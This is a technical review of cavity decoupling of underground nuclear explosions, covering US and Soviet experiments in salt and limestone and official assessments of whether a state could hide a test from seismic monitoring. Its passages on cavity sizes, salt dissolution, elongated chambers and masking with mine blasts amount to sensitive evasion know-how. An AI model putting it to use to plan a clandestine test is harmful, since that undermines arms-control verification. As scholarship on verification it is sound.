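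The National Research Council dates the explosions to 1959 in one passage and to 1961 in another. The Livermore laboratory's report, *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities*, covers December 1959 to March 1960. The first shot was on 17 December 1959, and Latter wrote on 16 March 1960 that the experiments were complete, so the whole series took place within three months. The 1961 date probably comes from the journal papers published that year, including *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* and *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Underground Cavities*.

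The theory predicted a decoupling factor of 132 for a cavity in salt compared with a coupled explosion in salt. The Livermore report gives a measured factor of more than 100, as long as the average pressure in the cavity stayed below about a fifth of the overburden pressure. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* gives 100, based mainly on instruments about 4 and 7 kilometres away that recorded 10 to 30 cycles per second. Latter's figure was 120. *Further Studies of the Seismic Characteristics of Russian Explosions in Cavities* (Murphy, Kitov and colleagues, 1996) puts the factor for the fully decoupled Cowboy shots at about 70. The explosions were the same, so the spread from 70 to 120 must come from the choice of instruments, frequencies and methods of analysis.

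The experimenters exploded a charge of about 1,000 pounds in the 12-foot sphere. By Latter's account, the decoupling factor was still 30 even though the cavity was undersized. *Calculations on Seismic Coupling of Underground Explosions in Salt* (Heusinkveld, 1981) gives the charge's weight as 929 pounds and the factor as about 20. The blast did so little damage that the experimenters used the sphere again for a charge of about 1,900 pounds, and the factor fell to between 10 and 15. Latter based his claim that a small cavity might hide a 20-kiloton explosion on these two shots.

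Latter also argued that the results applied to nuclear explosions. A nuclear explosion's initial spike of pressure on the cavity wall ends before the wall has had much time to respond, while the spike from a chemical charge lasts longer. He therefore thought that a nuclear explosion in an undersized cavity would be muffled at least as well as the Cowboy charges.

Heusinkveld's calculations partly support him. When Heusinkveld assumed a steady pressure in the Cowboy cavities, the calculated ground motion was far smaller than the recorded motion. Adding the spike and the reflected pressure waves that followed reduced the gap. For a nuclear explosion in a salt cavity, the spike made little difference. But the argument concerns only the pressure on the wall, and the strength of the salt matters too.

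### Salmon and Sterling

A nuclear test needed a much larger cavity. The United States made one on 22 October 1964 with Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton coupled explosion about 830 metres down in the Tatum salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. On 3 December 1966 it set off Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton device, in the centre of that cavity.

According to *Project Sterling. Project manager's report*, Sterling was the first decoupled underground nuclear explosion. The experimenters wanted to measure how the decoupling factor varied with frequency, test the accuracy of calculations for a cavity made by an explosion, and learn what practical problems came with reusing such a cavity.

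Accounts of the prediction differ. The National Research Council reports that a calculation made just before the test gave a factor of about 125. *Analysis of Ground Motion and Containment, Sterling Event* (Davis, 1968) reports that the Livermore laboratory had forecast a factor between 20 and 160, depending on how far Salmon had altered the salt in the cavity wall. The laboratory had good reason to be unsure, because drilling after Salmon had revealed fractures, sheared salt and veins of radioactive melt around the cavity.

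The measured decoupling factor was 72 ± 8, little more than half the central prediction but well within Livermore's range. Springer and colleagues published the result in 1968, and politicians later quoted it as a factor of 70 in arguments over test-ban treaties.

Sterling's 380 tons therefore sent out low-frequency waves about as strong as those from a coupled explosion of

380 ÷ 72 ≈ 5.3 tons

Because the factor is uncertain, this could be anywhere from 4.8 to 5.9 tons. *Experimental Results of USSR Nuclear Explosion Decoupling Measurements* (Adushkin, Kitov and Sultanov, 1992) reports that no station more than 240 kilometres away recorded the explosion.

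The muffling depended strongly on frequency. Davis used two stations, about 18 and 32 kilometres from the site, that had recorded both explosions with identical instruments. He scaled Salmon's signal down to Sterling's yield at fifteen frequencies. Compared with that scaled signal, Sterling's was weaker by a factor of about 50 at 0.4 cycles per second, about 200 between 2 and 5, and only about 15 at 29.

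The same report contains a cruder check on the decoupling factor. To be safe, the forecasters had assumed a factor of only 20. The ground moved 2.5 to 4 times less than forecast, which implies a factor of 50 to 80, although this rests on just five displacement measurements.

Scaling for yield probably explains some of the gap between Davis's decoupling factor of 200 and the accepted 72. The spectrum of a coupled explosion of a few kilotons begins to fall off at a few cycles per second, so the correction for yield changes with frequency in the same range where he found the highest factors. A later team reworked the data from both explosions and again got 72, so that figure is better supported for low-frequency waves.

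Before that reworking, the Sterling data had long been misunderstood. An early analysis had found that Sterling's spectrum began to fall off near 10 cycles per second, a quarter of the frequency the simplest theory predicted. This made it look as though the explosion had pushed the cavity wall far beyond its elastic limit. *Sterling revisited* (1987) traced the discrepancy to noise that the first analysis had not properly accounted for, and found that the corrected data agreed almost perfectly with the theory.

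Denny and Goodman (1990), in *A case study of the seismic source function*, then re-examined both explosions using data from the five seismic stations that had recorded both. They confirmed the factor of 72 and concluded that full decoupling in a cavity of this kind would give a factor only slightly higher. The pressure in Sterling's cavity had reached 0.9 times the overburden pressure, or 1.8 times the limit set by the Latter criterion, yet the explosion was still almost fully decoupled. The criterion therefore seems somewhat stricter than necessary. The explosion did damage the cavity wall, however, and the National Research Council notes that Denny and Goodman found inelastic effects as far as 80 metres from the centre, almost five times the cavity's radius.

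The agreement with theory also came only after the tests. To reproduce the ground motion recorded near Salmon, Heusinkveld had to assume that the salt had a shear strength of 8 megapascals, a quarter of the 32.6 measured in laboratory samples. With that strength, the calculated decoupling factor for Sterling was 108. Halving it, on the assumption that salt flowing inward had weakened the cavity wall, gave a factor of 65, closer to the measured low-frequency factor, which Heusinkveld took to be about 54. Anyone calculating the muffling before a test would need to know the strength of the salt in the wall, and the laboratory samples from this dome were a poor guide to it.

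### Azgir

The Soviet Union did much the same thing on a larger scale at Azgir, north of the Caspian Sea. On 22 December 1971 it set off a coupled explosion of 64 kilotons, 987 metres down in a salt dome. Soviet scientists later measured the resulting cavity with a laser rangefinder and found it dry and nearly spherical, with a radius of about 38 metres horizontally and 33 vertically. On 29 March 1976 they set off a second device, of 8 to 10 kilotons, inside it. A line of 17 portable stations, reaching 154 kilometres from the site, recorded the ground motion.

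The cavity was too small to decouple the 1976 explosion fully. The explosion released about twice as much energy per cubic metre of cavity as Sterling had.

The National Research Council gives magnitudes of 6.06 for the 1971 explosion and 4.06 for the one in 1976. A difference of 2.00 units means that the waves were 100 times weaker. Some of that drop came from the smaller yield. If amplitude is proportional to yield, a coupled explosion of 8 kilotons would have sent out waves 8 times weaker than the 64-kiloton explosion did, and one of 10 kilotons would have sent out waves 6.4 times weaker. The cavity accounts for the rest:

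100 ÷ 8 = 12.5

100 ÷ 6.4 ≈ 15.6

The council gives the decoupling factor as 12 to 15. Measurements close to the site fit the first step of this calculation, because Adushkin and his co-authors found that the coupled explosion produced waves about 100 times stronger than the explosion in the cavity at 1 to 3 cycles per second. Above 4 cycles per second, the ratio was only about 10.

Both inputs to the sum are open to question. Adushkin and his co-authors averaged the readings of four stations and got a magnitude of 4.35 instead of 4.06. And amplitude may grow more slowly than yield, as it does in the relation for the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which has a slope of 0.75. Each choice changes the result by a factor of nearly two:

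| Magnitude of the 1976 explosion | Decoupling factor if amplitude is proportional to yield | Decoupling factor with a slope of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.06 | 12–16 | 21–25 |
| 4.35 | 6–8 | 11–13 |

The second row compares magnitudes from different sets of stations, so it is less reliable than the first. All four results are still far below Sterling's 72.

Soviet scientists also expressed the muffling as a ratio of yields. Adushkin and colleagues calculated that the 1976 explosion looked like a coupled one of roughly 0.27 kilotons, and called the ratio of real to apparent yield, about 30, the "energy decoupling factor". This factor can't be compared directly with Sterling's 72, which is a ratio of amplitudes. Adushkin, Kitov and colleagues later matched the energy factor of 30 to an amplitude factor of 20 in *Seismic efficiency of decoupled nuclear explosions* (1993), and again concluded that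 the decoupling was only partial.

Explosions at Azgir also showed that the cavity has to contain air for decoupling to work. Between 1975 and 1979 the Soviet Union set off six nuclear explosions in a second cavity there that had filled with water. In *Seismic Source Characteristics of Nuclear Explosions in Water-filled Cavities*, Barker, Murphy and colleagues (2001) found no decoupling, and the explosions appeared to shake the rock more strongly than coupled ones would have.

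### Did stations abroad record the 1976 explosion?

Kitov (2026) writes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that the cavity hid the 1976 explosion from seismic observations outside the Soviet Union. But the National Research Council says that many stations in Europe and Asia recorded the explosion well and the signal reached Canada.

Kitov is wrong about detection, and the best evidence is a 1992 report that Kitov wrote with Adushkin and Sultanov. It lists readings from stations between 785 and 4,310 kilometres away, including one from Hagfors in Sweden. It also reproduces the explosion's entry in the bulletin of the International Seismological Centre, which collects readings from around the world. The centre had located the explosion using eight stations in Romania, Sweden, Finland and Norway.

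The bulletin, however, put the event about 350 kilometres north-west of its true position, and it was recorded as an earthquake. The National Research Council, by contrast, cites news reports from the time that someone had promptly recognised it as a decoupled nuclear test. Both accounts could be true, because intelligence agencies had their own stations and did not have to rely on a public bulletin. But the council's evidence is second-hand, while the bulletin records what civilian seismologists concluded. Kitov's claim would be much easier to defend if it were limited to identification by civilian seismologists.

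The explosion was also relatively easy to detect because its apparent yield was hundreds of tons, compared with about five for Sterling. The Soviet stations recorded on photographic paper with instruments poorly suited to weak high-frequency signals, but some still detected it thousands of kilometres away. Adushkin and his co-authors used these records to estimate that stations could detect a fully decoupled one-kiloton explosion at 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres, or at 2,500 kilometres if they used higher frequencies, but no explosion has tested this estimate.

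### Why the models missed

Azgir was a difficult test for the computer models because their makers had adjusted them to fit Sterling. The National Research Council examined two sets of calculations that reproduced Sterling's factor of 72 and predicted factors of 50 to 65 for the 1976 Azgir explosion. The measured factor of 12 to 15 is about a quarter of the predicted values, and the highest figure in the table above, 25, is half the lowest prediction.

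However, *Seismic decoupling with chemical and nuclear explosions in salt* (1994), by Glenn and Goldstein, reports good agreement between their model results and both the American and the Soviet pairs of nuclear explosions. A related paper, *Differences in seismic decoupling with chemical and nuclear explosives*, reports very good agreement with Cowboy as well.

The council says the opposite on both counts, and its reading is the stronger one. Glenn and Goldstein's calculations are among those it criticises. It relies on stations 785 to 2,760 kilometres from Azgir, whose readings agreed closely. Estimates from stations within 110 kilometres were much more scattered, but the council found that these too were well below the calculated values. Goldstein and Glenn themselves described prediction as difficult in the subtitle of a 1993 paper on the subject. Murphy, who produced the other set of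 calculations, has acknowledged that they do not fit explosions in undersized cavities.

Comparing the pressure in each cavity with the weight of the rock above it reveals a puzzle that better scaling wouldn't resolve. The Azgir pressure below is a rough estimate, scaled from Sterling's by energy, volume and depth.

| Explosion in salt | How the cavity was made | Cavity pressure ÷ overburden pressure | Decoupling factor |
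|---|---|---|---|
| Cowboy, small charges | mining | up to 0.2 | 70–120 |
| Sterling, 1966 | nuclear explosion | 0.9 | 72 |
| Azgir, 1976 | nuclear explosion | 1.5–2 | 12–15 |
| Cowboy, about 930 pounds | mining | about 6 | 20–30 |

From Sterling to Azgir, the factor drops by about four-fifths while the relative pressure only doubles. Yet the larger Cowboy charge produced three or four times the relative pressure of the Azgir explosion and had a higher factor. A single curve can't easily fit all four rows. Latter's argument about the pressure spike adds to the difficulty, because it implies that the chemical charge should have damaged the wall more than a nuclear explosion at the same average pressure.

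One possible explanation is that the cavity walls were different. Cowboy's cavities were cut into salt that had not been exposed to an explosion, while the salt around the Azgir cavity had been exposed to one of 64 kilotons. In *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* (1993), Glenn considered how the temperature of the salt after the first explosion might have affected the strength of the walls. Heusinkveld had calculated in 1981 how mined cavities compare with explosion-made ones, but could draw no firm conclusion because nobody knew how much an explosion weakens the surrounding salt.

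If weakened salt is the explanation, a mined cavity might muffle a large explosion better than the Azgir result suggests, which would help a state trying to hide a test. The experiments can't settle this, since according to the National Research Council there is no known case of a decoupled nuclear explosion in a mined salt cavity.

### Limestone and other rock

Salt is unusual rock, and many countries have none at their test sites. The best data on harder rock come from an early Soviet experiment. In the summer of 1960, Soviet scientists set off 22 chemical charges in a uranium mine in Kirghizia (now Kyrgyzstan), 12 of them in cavities. Sadovsky had ruled out Soviet decoupling experiments that May, though he may have been speaking only of the joint research programme. American researchers did not get to work with the data until the 1990s.

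Murphy and Kitov's team reports that the mine was in hard limestone and the chambers were 290 metres below the surface. Three chambers were spheres with radii of 1.81, 2.88 and 4.92 metres, and two were elongated. The charges weighed 0.1, 1 or 6 tons, and instruments in the mine recorded the ground motion from about 10 to 250 metres away. This design allowed the Soviet scientists to study several things that Cowboy had not.

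Elastic theory predicts that enlarging a cavity beyond the size needed for full decoupling leaves the low-frequency signal unchanged. Murphy and colleagues tested this by comparing 0.1-ton charges in all three spheres, and found no difference in the signal. They then divided the ground displacement by the size of the charge for every shot in the centre of a sphere. The results stayed within about 25 per cent of their average, although the largest charge was 60 times the smallest and the cavity radius relative to the charge varied nearly fourfold.

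They also studied the effect of the cavity's shape. A state planning a secret test would want to know whether a tunnel works as well as a sphere, because a tunnel of the same volume is much easier to dig. The most elongated chamber was 12 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1 metre high. A charge in its centre moved the surrounding rock about as much as the same charge in a sphere of equal volume.

The position of the charge mattered more. A one-ton charge placed a metre from the wall of the largest sphere had a maximum decoupling factor of about 10, compared with about 25 for a one-ton charge in the centre of the middle-sized sphere.

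The factor of 25 is the weakest part of the analysis. An earlier report by the same group had given 50, which the researchers halved when they found a calibration error. Peak readings survived from more than 250 instruments, but few recordings were complete enough to compare frequency by frequency, and the factor depends on a single recording of the cavity explosion. Experts have also disagreed about what it represents. In 1992 Adushkin, Kitov and Sultanov wrote that the Kirghizia tests achieved only partial decoupling. By 1996, when they wrote a report with Murphy, they regarded the explosion as fully decoupled, so 25 would be close to the largest factor possible for a chemical charge in this limestone. The comparison between spheres of different sizes favours this later view.

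Results from other chemical explosions in hard rock are consistent with this but do not narrow the range much. The National Research Council gives decoupling factors of about 20 to 40 for charges from a few pounds to about 10 tons. Murphy's team cites factors from 10 to 70 for tests in a limestone mine near Magdalena, New Mexico, but the chambers were open to the rest of the mine and the pressure escaped through a passage. The council considers 40 a more suitable maximum than 70 for hard rock. That is reasonable for the chemical data, but a nuclear explosion concentrates far more energy in a small volume than a chemical charge does, and nobody has measured how that changes the factor in hard rock.

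The United States came closest to filling the gap with Mill Yard, a small nuclear explosion in soft rock at the Nevada test site in 1985. The device was in a hemispherical cavity with a radius of about 11 metres. The National Research Council concludes that the explosion may have been considerably decoupled, but the amount is uncertain.

Even a precise result would have applied only to very small explosions. The council calculates that fully decoupling one kiloton in the same rock would require a spherical cavity about 40 metres in radius, with 96 times the volume of the Mill Yard cavity. Since the volume needed is proportional to the yield, Mill Yard's cavity was big enough to fully decouple about 10 tons. Two somewhat larger explosions in cavities of the same size may have been slightly decoupled. Workers later released 5.9 curies of radioactive material into the atmosphere when they ventilated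 the Mill Yard tunnel.

### Extrapolating to larger explosions

These experiments leave no real doubt that cavity decoupling works. In salt, a factor of about 70 is well established for an explosion of 0.38 kilotons. The physical case for extrapolating that factor to 5 or 10 kilotons is fairly good. If the cavity grows in proportion to the yield and the rock stays the same, elastic theory gives the same low-frequency factor at any yield, and the Kirghizia charges followed that rule over a sixtyfold range. But the largest of those charges was only 6 tons. A cavity for several kilotons would have thousands of square metres of wall, which makes a crack or a weak layer more likely.

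There is much less evidence for undersized cavities. The only nuclear measurement is the Azgir explosion, and it contradicted both Latter's expectation of a gentle decline in decoupling and models fitted to Sterling. If a tester built a cavity of the same relative size as Sterling's and the device turned out twice as powerful as planned, the two nuclear results suggest that the decoupling factor would fall from about 70 to about 15. The signal would then be roughly nine times as strong as the tester expected, a difference of almost one unit of magnitude.

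Murphy and his co-authors wrote in 1996 that the experimental data were too sparse and uncertain to settle the main questions about decoupling, and that the models depended on poorly known properties of rock. More nuclear tests in cavities could have answered some of those questions while underground testing continued. The National Research Council found it surprising that there had been so few, given how often people had cited decoupling as an obstacle to a test ban. It reports that before 1996 the United States did not consider such experiments important enough to fund, except at very small yields.

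## Whether a state could hide a test this way: assessments from 1986 to 2012

By the late 1980s specialists had largely stopped arguing about whether a large cavity muffles a nuclear explosion. Garbin wrote in *Estimation of partial decoupling of cavity events*, a report from the Sandia weapons laboratory, that "the problem is not whether it can be done" but the expense of mining a cavity big enough for a test of any reasonable size. Specialists now argued about whether a state could dig the cavity and test in it without leaving evidence that anyone would recognise. The answer depends partly on how well other countries can detect tests, so better seismometers can change it even without new knowledge about cavities.

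### High-frequency waves

In *An evaluation of seismic decoupling and underground nuclear test monitoring* (1986), the American scientists Evernden, Archambeau and Cranswick proposed that monitors recover much of the signal a cavity hides by using waves of around 30 cycles per second, far above the roughly one cycle per second at which seismologists measure P-wave magnitudes. A cavity muffles high frequencies less, so a decoupled test should be easier to detect at those frequencies.

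Decoupling reduces an explosion's seismic signal less at high frequencies because it changes the shape of the spectrum. The spectrum is roughly flat at low frequencies and falls off above a corner frequency, which is lower when the explosion damages more rock. The National Research Council reproduces calculations that put the corner frequency at 2 cycles per second for a coupled 10-kiloton explosion and at 12.5 for a fully decoupled one. Between those frequencies, the coupled signal weakens as frequency rises while the decoupled signal stays nearly level, so the gap between them narrows. The computed decoupling factor falls from about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 near 10 cycles per second.

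For smaller explosions, the same drop happens at higher frequencies. At one kiloton, the computed decoupling factor is still 30 at about 15 cycles per second and falls to 10 at about 25. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) gives a lower figure, about 7 at 20 cycles per second, based on the Salmon and Sterling recordings scaled to one kiloton. The office considered the high-frequency factor less certain than the low-frequency one because the instruments that recorded Salmon were unreliable above 20 cycles per second.

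The factor falls because the coupled explosion's signal weakens, while the muffled one gets no stronger, so high frequencies help monitors only if the ground is quiet enough at those frequencies and the waves are still detectable when they reach the station. Early results from the Soviet Union were encouraging. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. One recording, made 255 kilometres from a 10-ton chemical explosion, showed the blast clearly even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving at the same time. A fully decoupled 700-ton explosion in salt would produce a signal about as large as that 10-ton blast.

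Many seismologists were still unconvinced. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they disagreed about how far to extrapolate from American experience and a few stations near one Soviet test site to the whole Soviet Union, and some refused on principle to do so. The proposal also relied partly on a model in which an earthquake's spectrum falls off more steeply at high frequencies than an explosion's, which would have made explosions stand out. Later observations of earthquakes at 10 to 30 cycles per second fitted the gentler falloff assumed for explosions. Even a perfect method of ruling out earthquakes would have left quarry blasts, the main obstacle to identifying small events.

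Later evidence on detection has favoured Evernden and colleagues. The National Research Council reports that stations often record waves of up to 20 cycles per second in most of Russia, near the Chinese and Indian test sites and throughout North Korea. Stations in north-east China have recorded chemical explosions of one or two tons from about 300 kilometres away. The council also makes a simpler argument that does not depend on high frequencies. A fully decoupled one-kiloton explosion produces a seismic signal about as large as that of a coupled explosion of about 15 tons, and the International Monitoring System, the CTBT's worldwide network of seismic and other stations, can detect a coupled explosion of that size at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site.

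### How large a test could a state hide?

Specialists mostly agreed that decoupling was impractical above 10 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment considered it not credible at those yields because a state could not secretly build a cavity that was large and strong enough, and the muffled signal would have a good chance of being detected anyway. The National Research Council also reports general agreement on this limit and cites Turnbull, one of the specialists who took the threat most seriously.

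The Office of Technology Assessment found opinion divided about tests below 10 kilotons. Three congressional committees had requested the study. Its advisory panel included William Colby, a former director of the CIA, scientists from the weapons laboratories, and several seismologists, including John Murphy, Paul Richards and Lynn Sykes. Evernden and Archambeau took part in its workshop on evasion. Most experts thought that a good network inside the Soviet Union, combined with strict treaty rules on large chemical explosions, could monitor a limit of about 5 kilotons. Individual estimates ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons. The office saw no convincing evidence that anyone could reliably identify a decoupled test below 1 or 2 kilotons.

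Much of that spread comes from a difference of half a magnitude unit in the assumed identification threshold. The cautious estimate was that stations inside the Soviet Union could identify events down to magnitude 3.5, but many specialists expected 3.0. The office equated magnitude 3.0 with a fully decoupled explosion of 2.6 to 3.8 kilotons. If amplitude is proportional to yield, magnitude 3.5 corresponds to 8 to 12 kilotons. The choice of threshold therefore changes the estimate of the largest test a state could hide by a factor of three, even when assumptions about cavities are the same.

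Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, concluded in 1996 that a state could strongly muffle an explosion of a few kilotons or more only in a salt dome, a large bulb of salt that has pushed up through other rock. He thought a secret test of that size in hard rock very unlikely, even for a country with long experience of testing.

Leith (2001) was much less reassuring in *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing*, a preliminary report issued by his employer, the US Geological Survey. He concluded that almost any country could build a cavity for a test of less than one kiloton, and that hard-rock cavities for tests of up to about 10 kilotons were feasible, though increasingly difficult to build and requiring a great deal of expertise. He thought monitoring networks limited this kind of evasion more than geology or engineering did, but he relied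 on other people's estimates of the networks' capabilities, which were outside the scope of his paper. He also discussed only briefly how a country might conceal the digging.

The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) came from a committee with extensive access to classified material. John Holdren of Harvard chaired it, and the members included Richards, Panofsky and Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The committee found that a state could not count on hiding a test of more than 1 or 2 kilotons, even with a method such as decoupling. The finding assumed a fully working International Monitoring System, which did not yet exist.

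The National Research Council's 2012 report updated that study. Its appendix on evasion, based on work by a subcommittee of seismologists, goes further than the 2002 finding. It calls decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kilotons, with decoupling factors of 50 to 100, "not credible" for the countries that concern the United States, and says monitors would probably detect them.

| Assessment | Largest test a state might hide | What it lacked |
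|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1988 | about 10 kilotons with monitoring stations only outside the Soviet Union, about 5 with stations inside | recordings from most of the Soviet Union |
| Sykes, 1996 | a few kilotons, in salt domes | any nuclear test in a mined salt cavity or a large hard-rock one |
| Leith, 2001 | about 10 kilotons | any fully decoupled nuclear test in hard rock, and its own study of detection |
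| National Academy of Sciences, 2002 | 1 to 2 kilotons | the complete monitoring network it assumed |
| National Research Council, 2012 | less than 1 kiloton, and about half a kiloton in hard rock | new nuclear tests in cavities |

The limits fall over time, but the assessments addressed different questions. Leith asked mainly what a state could build. The Office of Technology Assessment asked what monitors could rule out with high confidence, and the two academy committees asked what a cheating state could count on hiding. Monitors might be unable to rule out a 2-kiloton test even though the state would find it too risky to attempt.

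The office noted that a slight chance of detection may be enough to deter a government from cheating, while the other country usually wants much stronger assurance. People who insist on certainty will never be satisfied, because no technology can prove that nobody has set off a very small explosion. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* therefore describes a verifiable complete ban as "a contradiction in terms".

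The assessments were not independent of one another. Richards and Panofsky served on both the 1988 panel and the 2002 committee. Murphy, another member of the 1988 panel, contributed to or reviewed Leith's paper, and the 2012 report took its decoupling factor for Azgir from Sykes. Detection improved between 1988 and 2012, with sensitive new stations across Russia, China, the Middle East and other parts of Asia. New experiments on cavities did not cause the drop over that period, since the National Research Council found little new on decoupling itself in the decade before its report.

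### The limits of salt and hard rock

Salt is the best rock for a decoupling cavity, but many countries do not have it in the right place. The National Research Council lists no known salt deposits in North Korea and no salt thick enough at the Russian, Chinese, Indian or Pakistani test sites. China and Iran have widespread deposits elsewhere. Most salt regions have few earthquakes, so even a small seismic event there would attract attention. Iran is an exception, and Leith lists Iraq, Syria and parts of China and Russia as others.

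The easiest cavities to reuse are those left by earlier nuclear explosions, but they are few and well known. To create a cavity that will fully decouple a later test, a coupled explosion must be 14 to 20 times as powerful as that test. Soviet explosions left eight cavities suitable for tests of at least one kiloton, up to a maximum of 4.2 kilotons, and all eight are now in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan. The cavities in Russia are big enough only for tests of less than a kiloton.

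A state could instead dissolve a cavity out of the salt with water, as storage companies do. Such cavities normally stay full of brine, oil or gas, which helps hold up the roof. Brine would not muffle an explosion, but an empty cavity might collapse. Salt also flows slowly under pressure, so an air-filled cavity much deeper than a kilometre closes, while a shallow one may not contain the explosion. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used nuclear explosions to make 15 cavities near Astrakhan for storing gas condensate. Most, and perhaps all, closed within several years.

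Hard rock is far more common, but it has joints and faults at every scale, which weaken large cavities and let gas escape. The largest existing caverns in hard rock are also often too shallow. The underground ice rink that Norway built for the 1994 Winter Olympics has a roof spanning 61 metres, but the top of the cavern is only 25 to 50 metres below the surface.

Muffling is also expected to be weaker in hard rock. The National Research Council puts the maximum factor there at 40, because chemical explosions have reached a factor of 70 only in salt. A state hiding a test would have to assume a lower factor, since computer models that failed to match both Sterling and Azgir in salt are unlikely to do better in fractured granite. The council suggests that a cautious tester would count on a factor of 10 to 20 and keep the yield below 500 tons.

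The Office of Technology Assessment had reported a decoupling factor of 70 for Mill Yard, the American test in soft rock. That would mean decoupling does not work much better in salt than in soft rock, but the office noted that the coupled explosion used for comparison was about 100 times as powerful and in a different place.

Leith's limit for hard rock also depends on an old estimate of cavity size. He took the radius of 20 metres for one kiloton in granite from the 1988 report, although Sykes had already objected that the figure was poorly determined. Murphy later concluded that hard rock needs nearly the same radius as salt, about 25 metres. That doubles the required volume, so a cavity that Leith thought suitable for 10 kilotons would fully decouple only about 5.

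### Digging, leaks and secrecy

The National Research Council's appendix ends its discussion of decoupling with a long list of questions that a government would have to answer before trying it. They cover the rock, the digging, radioactive gas, the size of the signal, the yield and the number of people who would know. The council doesn't estimate the probability of success on any of these points. It bases its conclusion on the judgement that a state would have to succeed on all of them at once.

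**Excavation.** Fully decoupling a 5-kiloton explosion in salt requires a spherical cavity about 73 metres across, with a volume of some 200,000 cubic metres. Dissolving that much salt would use about 1.4 million cubic metres of fresh water, by the industry's rule of thumb of seven volumes of water per volume of salt. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the work to take many months of continuous pumping. Water is scarce in many of the salt regions of Iran, Pakistan and north-western China, and the state would also have to dispose of the brine. In hard rock, miners would have to dispose of a comparable volume of broken stone.

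Satellites might well spot such a project without revealing its purpose. Both the Office of Technology Assessment and Leith point out that salt regions already contain legitimate mining and storage works, so seeing another would prove little. This weakens the argument that excavation would expose a planned test, but mainly for countries that have such industries. Suspicion alone could also lead other governments to watch the site more closely.

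A test leaves radioactive xenon and other noble gases, which do not react with rock and can seep out through cracks. Ordinary underground tests often leaked. Leith reports that gas escaped from about half of the 345 tests at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan and from 28 of the 42 on Novaya Zemlya. The council thinks decoupled tests in hard rock would be more likely to leak than ordinary ones, because the shock does not melt the surrounding rock and the cracks do not heal.

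The Soviet record may understate how well a careful team could contain a test, because Soviet testers did not worry much about slow seepage. Of 140 French tests in the Pacific, which were generally buried deeper for their yield, 121 showed no sign of failed containment. However, nearly all of these Soviet and French tests were coupled explosions. Vitaly Adushkin, a Russian specialist with access to the Soviet data, told Leith he thought a decoupled test of 1 to 10 kilotons could feasibly be contained in hard rock, though Leith describes this opinion as speculative. Containment is much less of an obstacle in salt, which seals itself.

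**An uncertain yield.** Governments test weapons partly because they don't know how powerful a new design will be. If a device exceeds its planned yield, the explosion may damage the cavity wall and reduce much of the muffling, as comparing Sterling and Azgir suggests. This risk is greatest for a country with little testing experience. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have carried out decoupled nuclear tests.

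Miners, weapon designers, instrument crews and the officials who used the results would all have to keep the test secret. Besides seismology, the Office of Technology Assessment lists intercepted communications, defectors, agents and leaks as ways a test could be discovered.

The office's hardest case was a decoupled test set off at the same moment as a large industrial blast, which would either mask the signal or provide an innocent explanation for it. By 2012 this method of evasion looked less promising. Mines usually fire their charges in a rapid sequence, which breaks rock efficiently but produces much weaker seismic waves than a single explosion of the same total size. A nuclear explosion releases its energy all at once, so it tends to stand out. Analysts also have many recordings from the few mines whose blasts regularly exceed magnitude 3.5, and can compare each new event with earlier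 ones.

New weapon designs have usually needed several tests, so a state might have to hide more than one. The National Research Council calculates that a state with a 90 per cent chance of hiding one test has an 81 per cent chance of hiding two and a 73 per cent chance of hiding three. This assumes that the chance of hiding each test is independent of the others. If the nearest stations missed the first test, however, they would probably miss an identical one in the same cavity, so the chance of hiding every test may fall more slowly. But if monitors recorded repeated events at one spot, those events would look suspicious.

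A government may also need only one test. The council concedes that an established nuclear power could use a single explosion to check a warhead repair, and a new nuclear power could use one to confirm that its first bomb works.

### The case for taking the threat seriously

Turnbull argued in papers of 1995 and 2002 that large cavities could hide tests of well over one kiloton. He also claimed that the Soviet Union had carried out two evasive nuclear explosions in mines, one on the Kola Peninsula in 1972 and one in Ukraine in 1979. The National Research Council replied that monitors detected both. It is plainly right about the Kola explosion, which had a yield of 2.1 kilotons. Forty-seven openly operating stations recorded it at magnitude 4.6, so it was not decoupled.

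The Ukrainian case supports Turnbull more than the council allows. The explosion, of about a third of a kiloton, took place in a coal mine at noon on 16 September 1979. *The New York Times* reported it in 1992, and a year later Frode Ringdal and Paul Richards published an analysis of its magnitude 3.3 signal, which a Norwegian array had recorded. The council cites nobody who had identified the explosion as nuclear in the 13 years before the newspaper report. Soft rock probably weakened the signal, so the episode provides no evidence about cavities. But it shows that seismometers can record a nuclear explosion without the public learning what it was. The council adds, reasonably, that the newer arrays of 1993 would have recorded it much better.

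Murphy's work made the engineering look easier. A long chamber is simpler to build in hard rock than a sphere, because a roof's stability depends mainly on its narrowest span. In 1991 he and Jeffry Stevens calculated that chambers four times as long as they were wide would muffle an explosion effectively. The Soviet charges in Kirghizia, which Murphy and colleagues later analysed, supported this for limestone. Leith treated it as an important change since 1988, when the lack of suitable spheres had seemed to limit decoupling in hard rock to a kiloton or two. The council answers that a long chamber has more wall than a sphere of the same volume and so meets more cracks, and that the blast hits its nearest walls harder. These objections are fair, but they concern leaks and damage more than low-frequency muffling, and the only measurements of that muffling favour Murphy.

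Leith also cited a 100-ton chemical explosion in July 2000 that the standard identification tests classified as an earthquake. It was set off to calibrate seismic stations and registered magnitude 4.0. A fully decoupled nuclear test of several kilotons would register a lower magnitude.

NORSAR's *Analysis of cavity-decoupled chemical explosions* (2002), from a Norwegian project funded by the US Defense Department, called decoupling the most effective way to evade detection and therefore one of the most probable forms of violation. This ranking of methods does not mean that a violation is likely.

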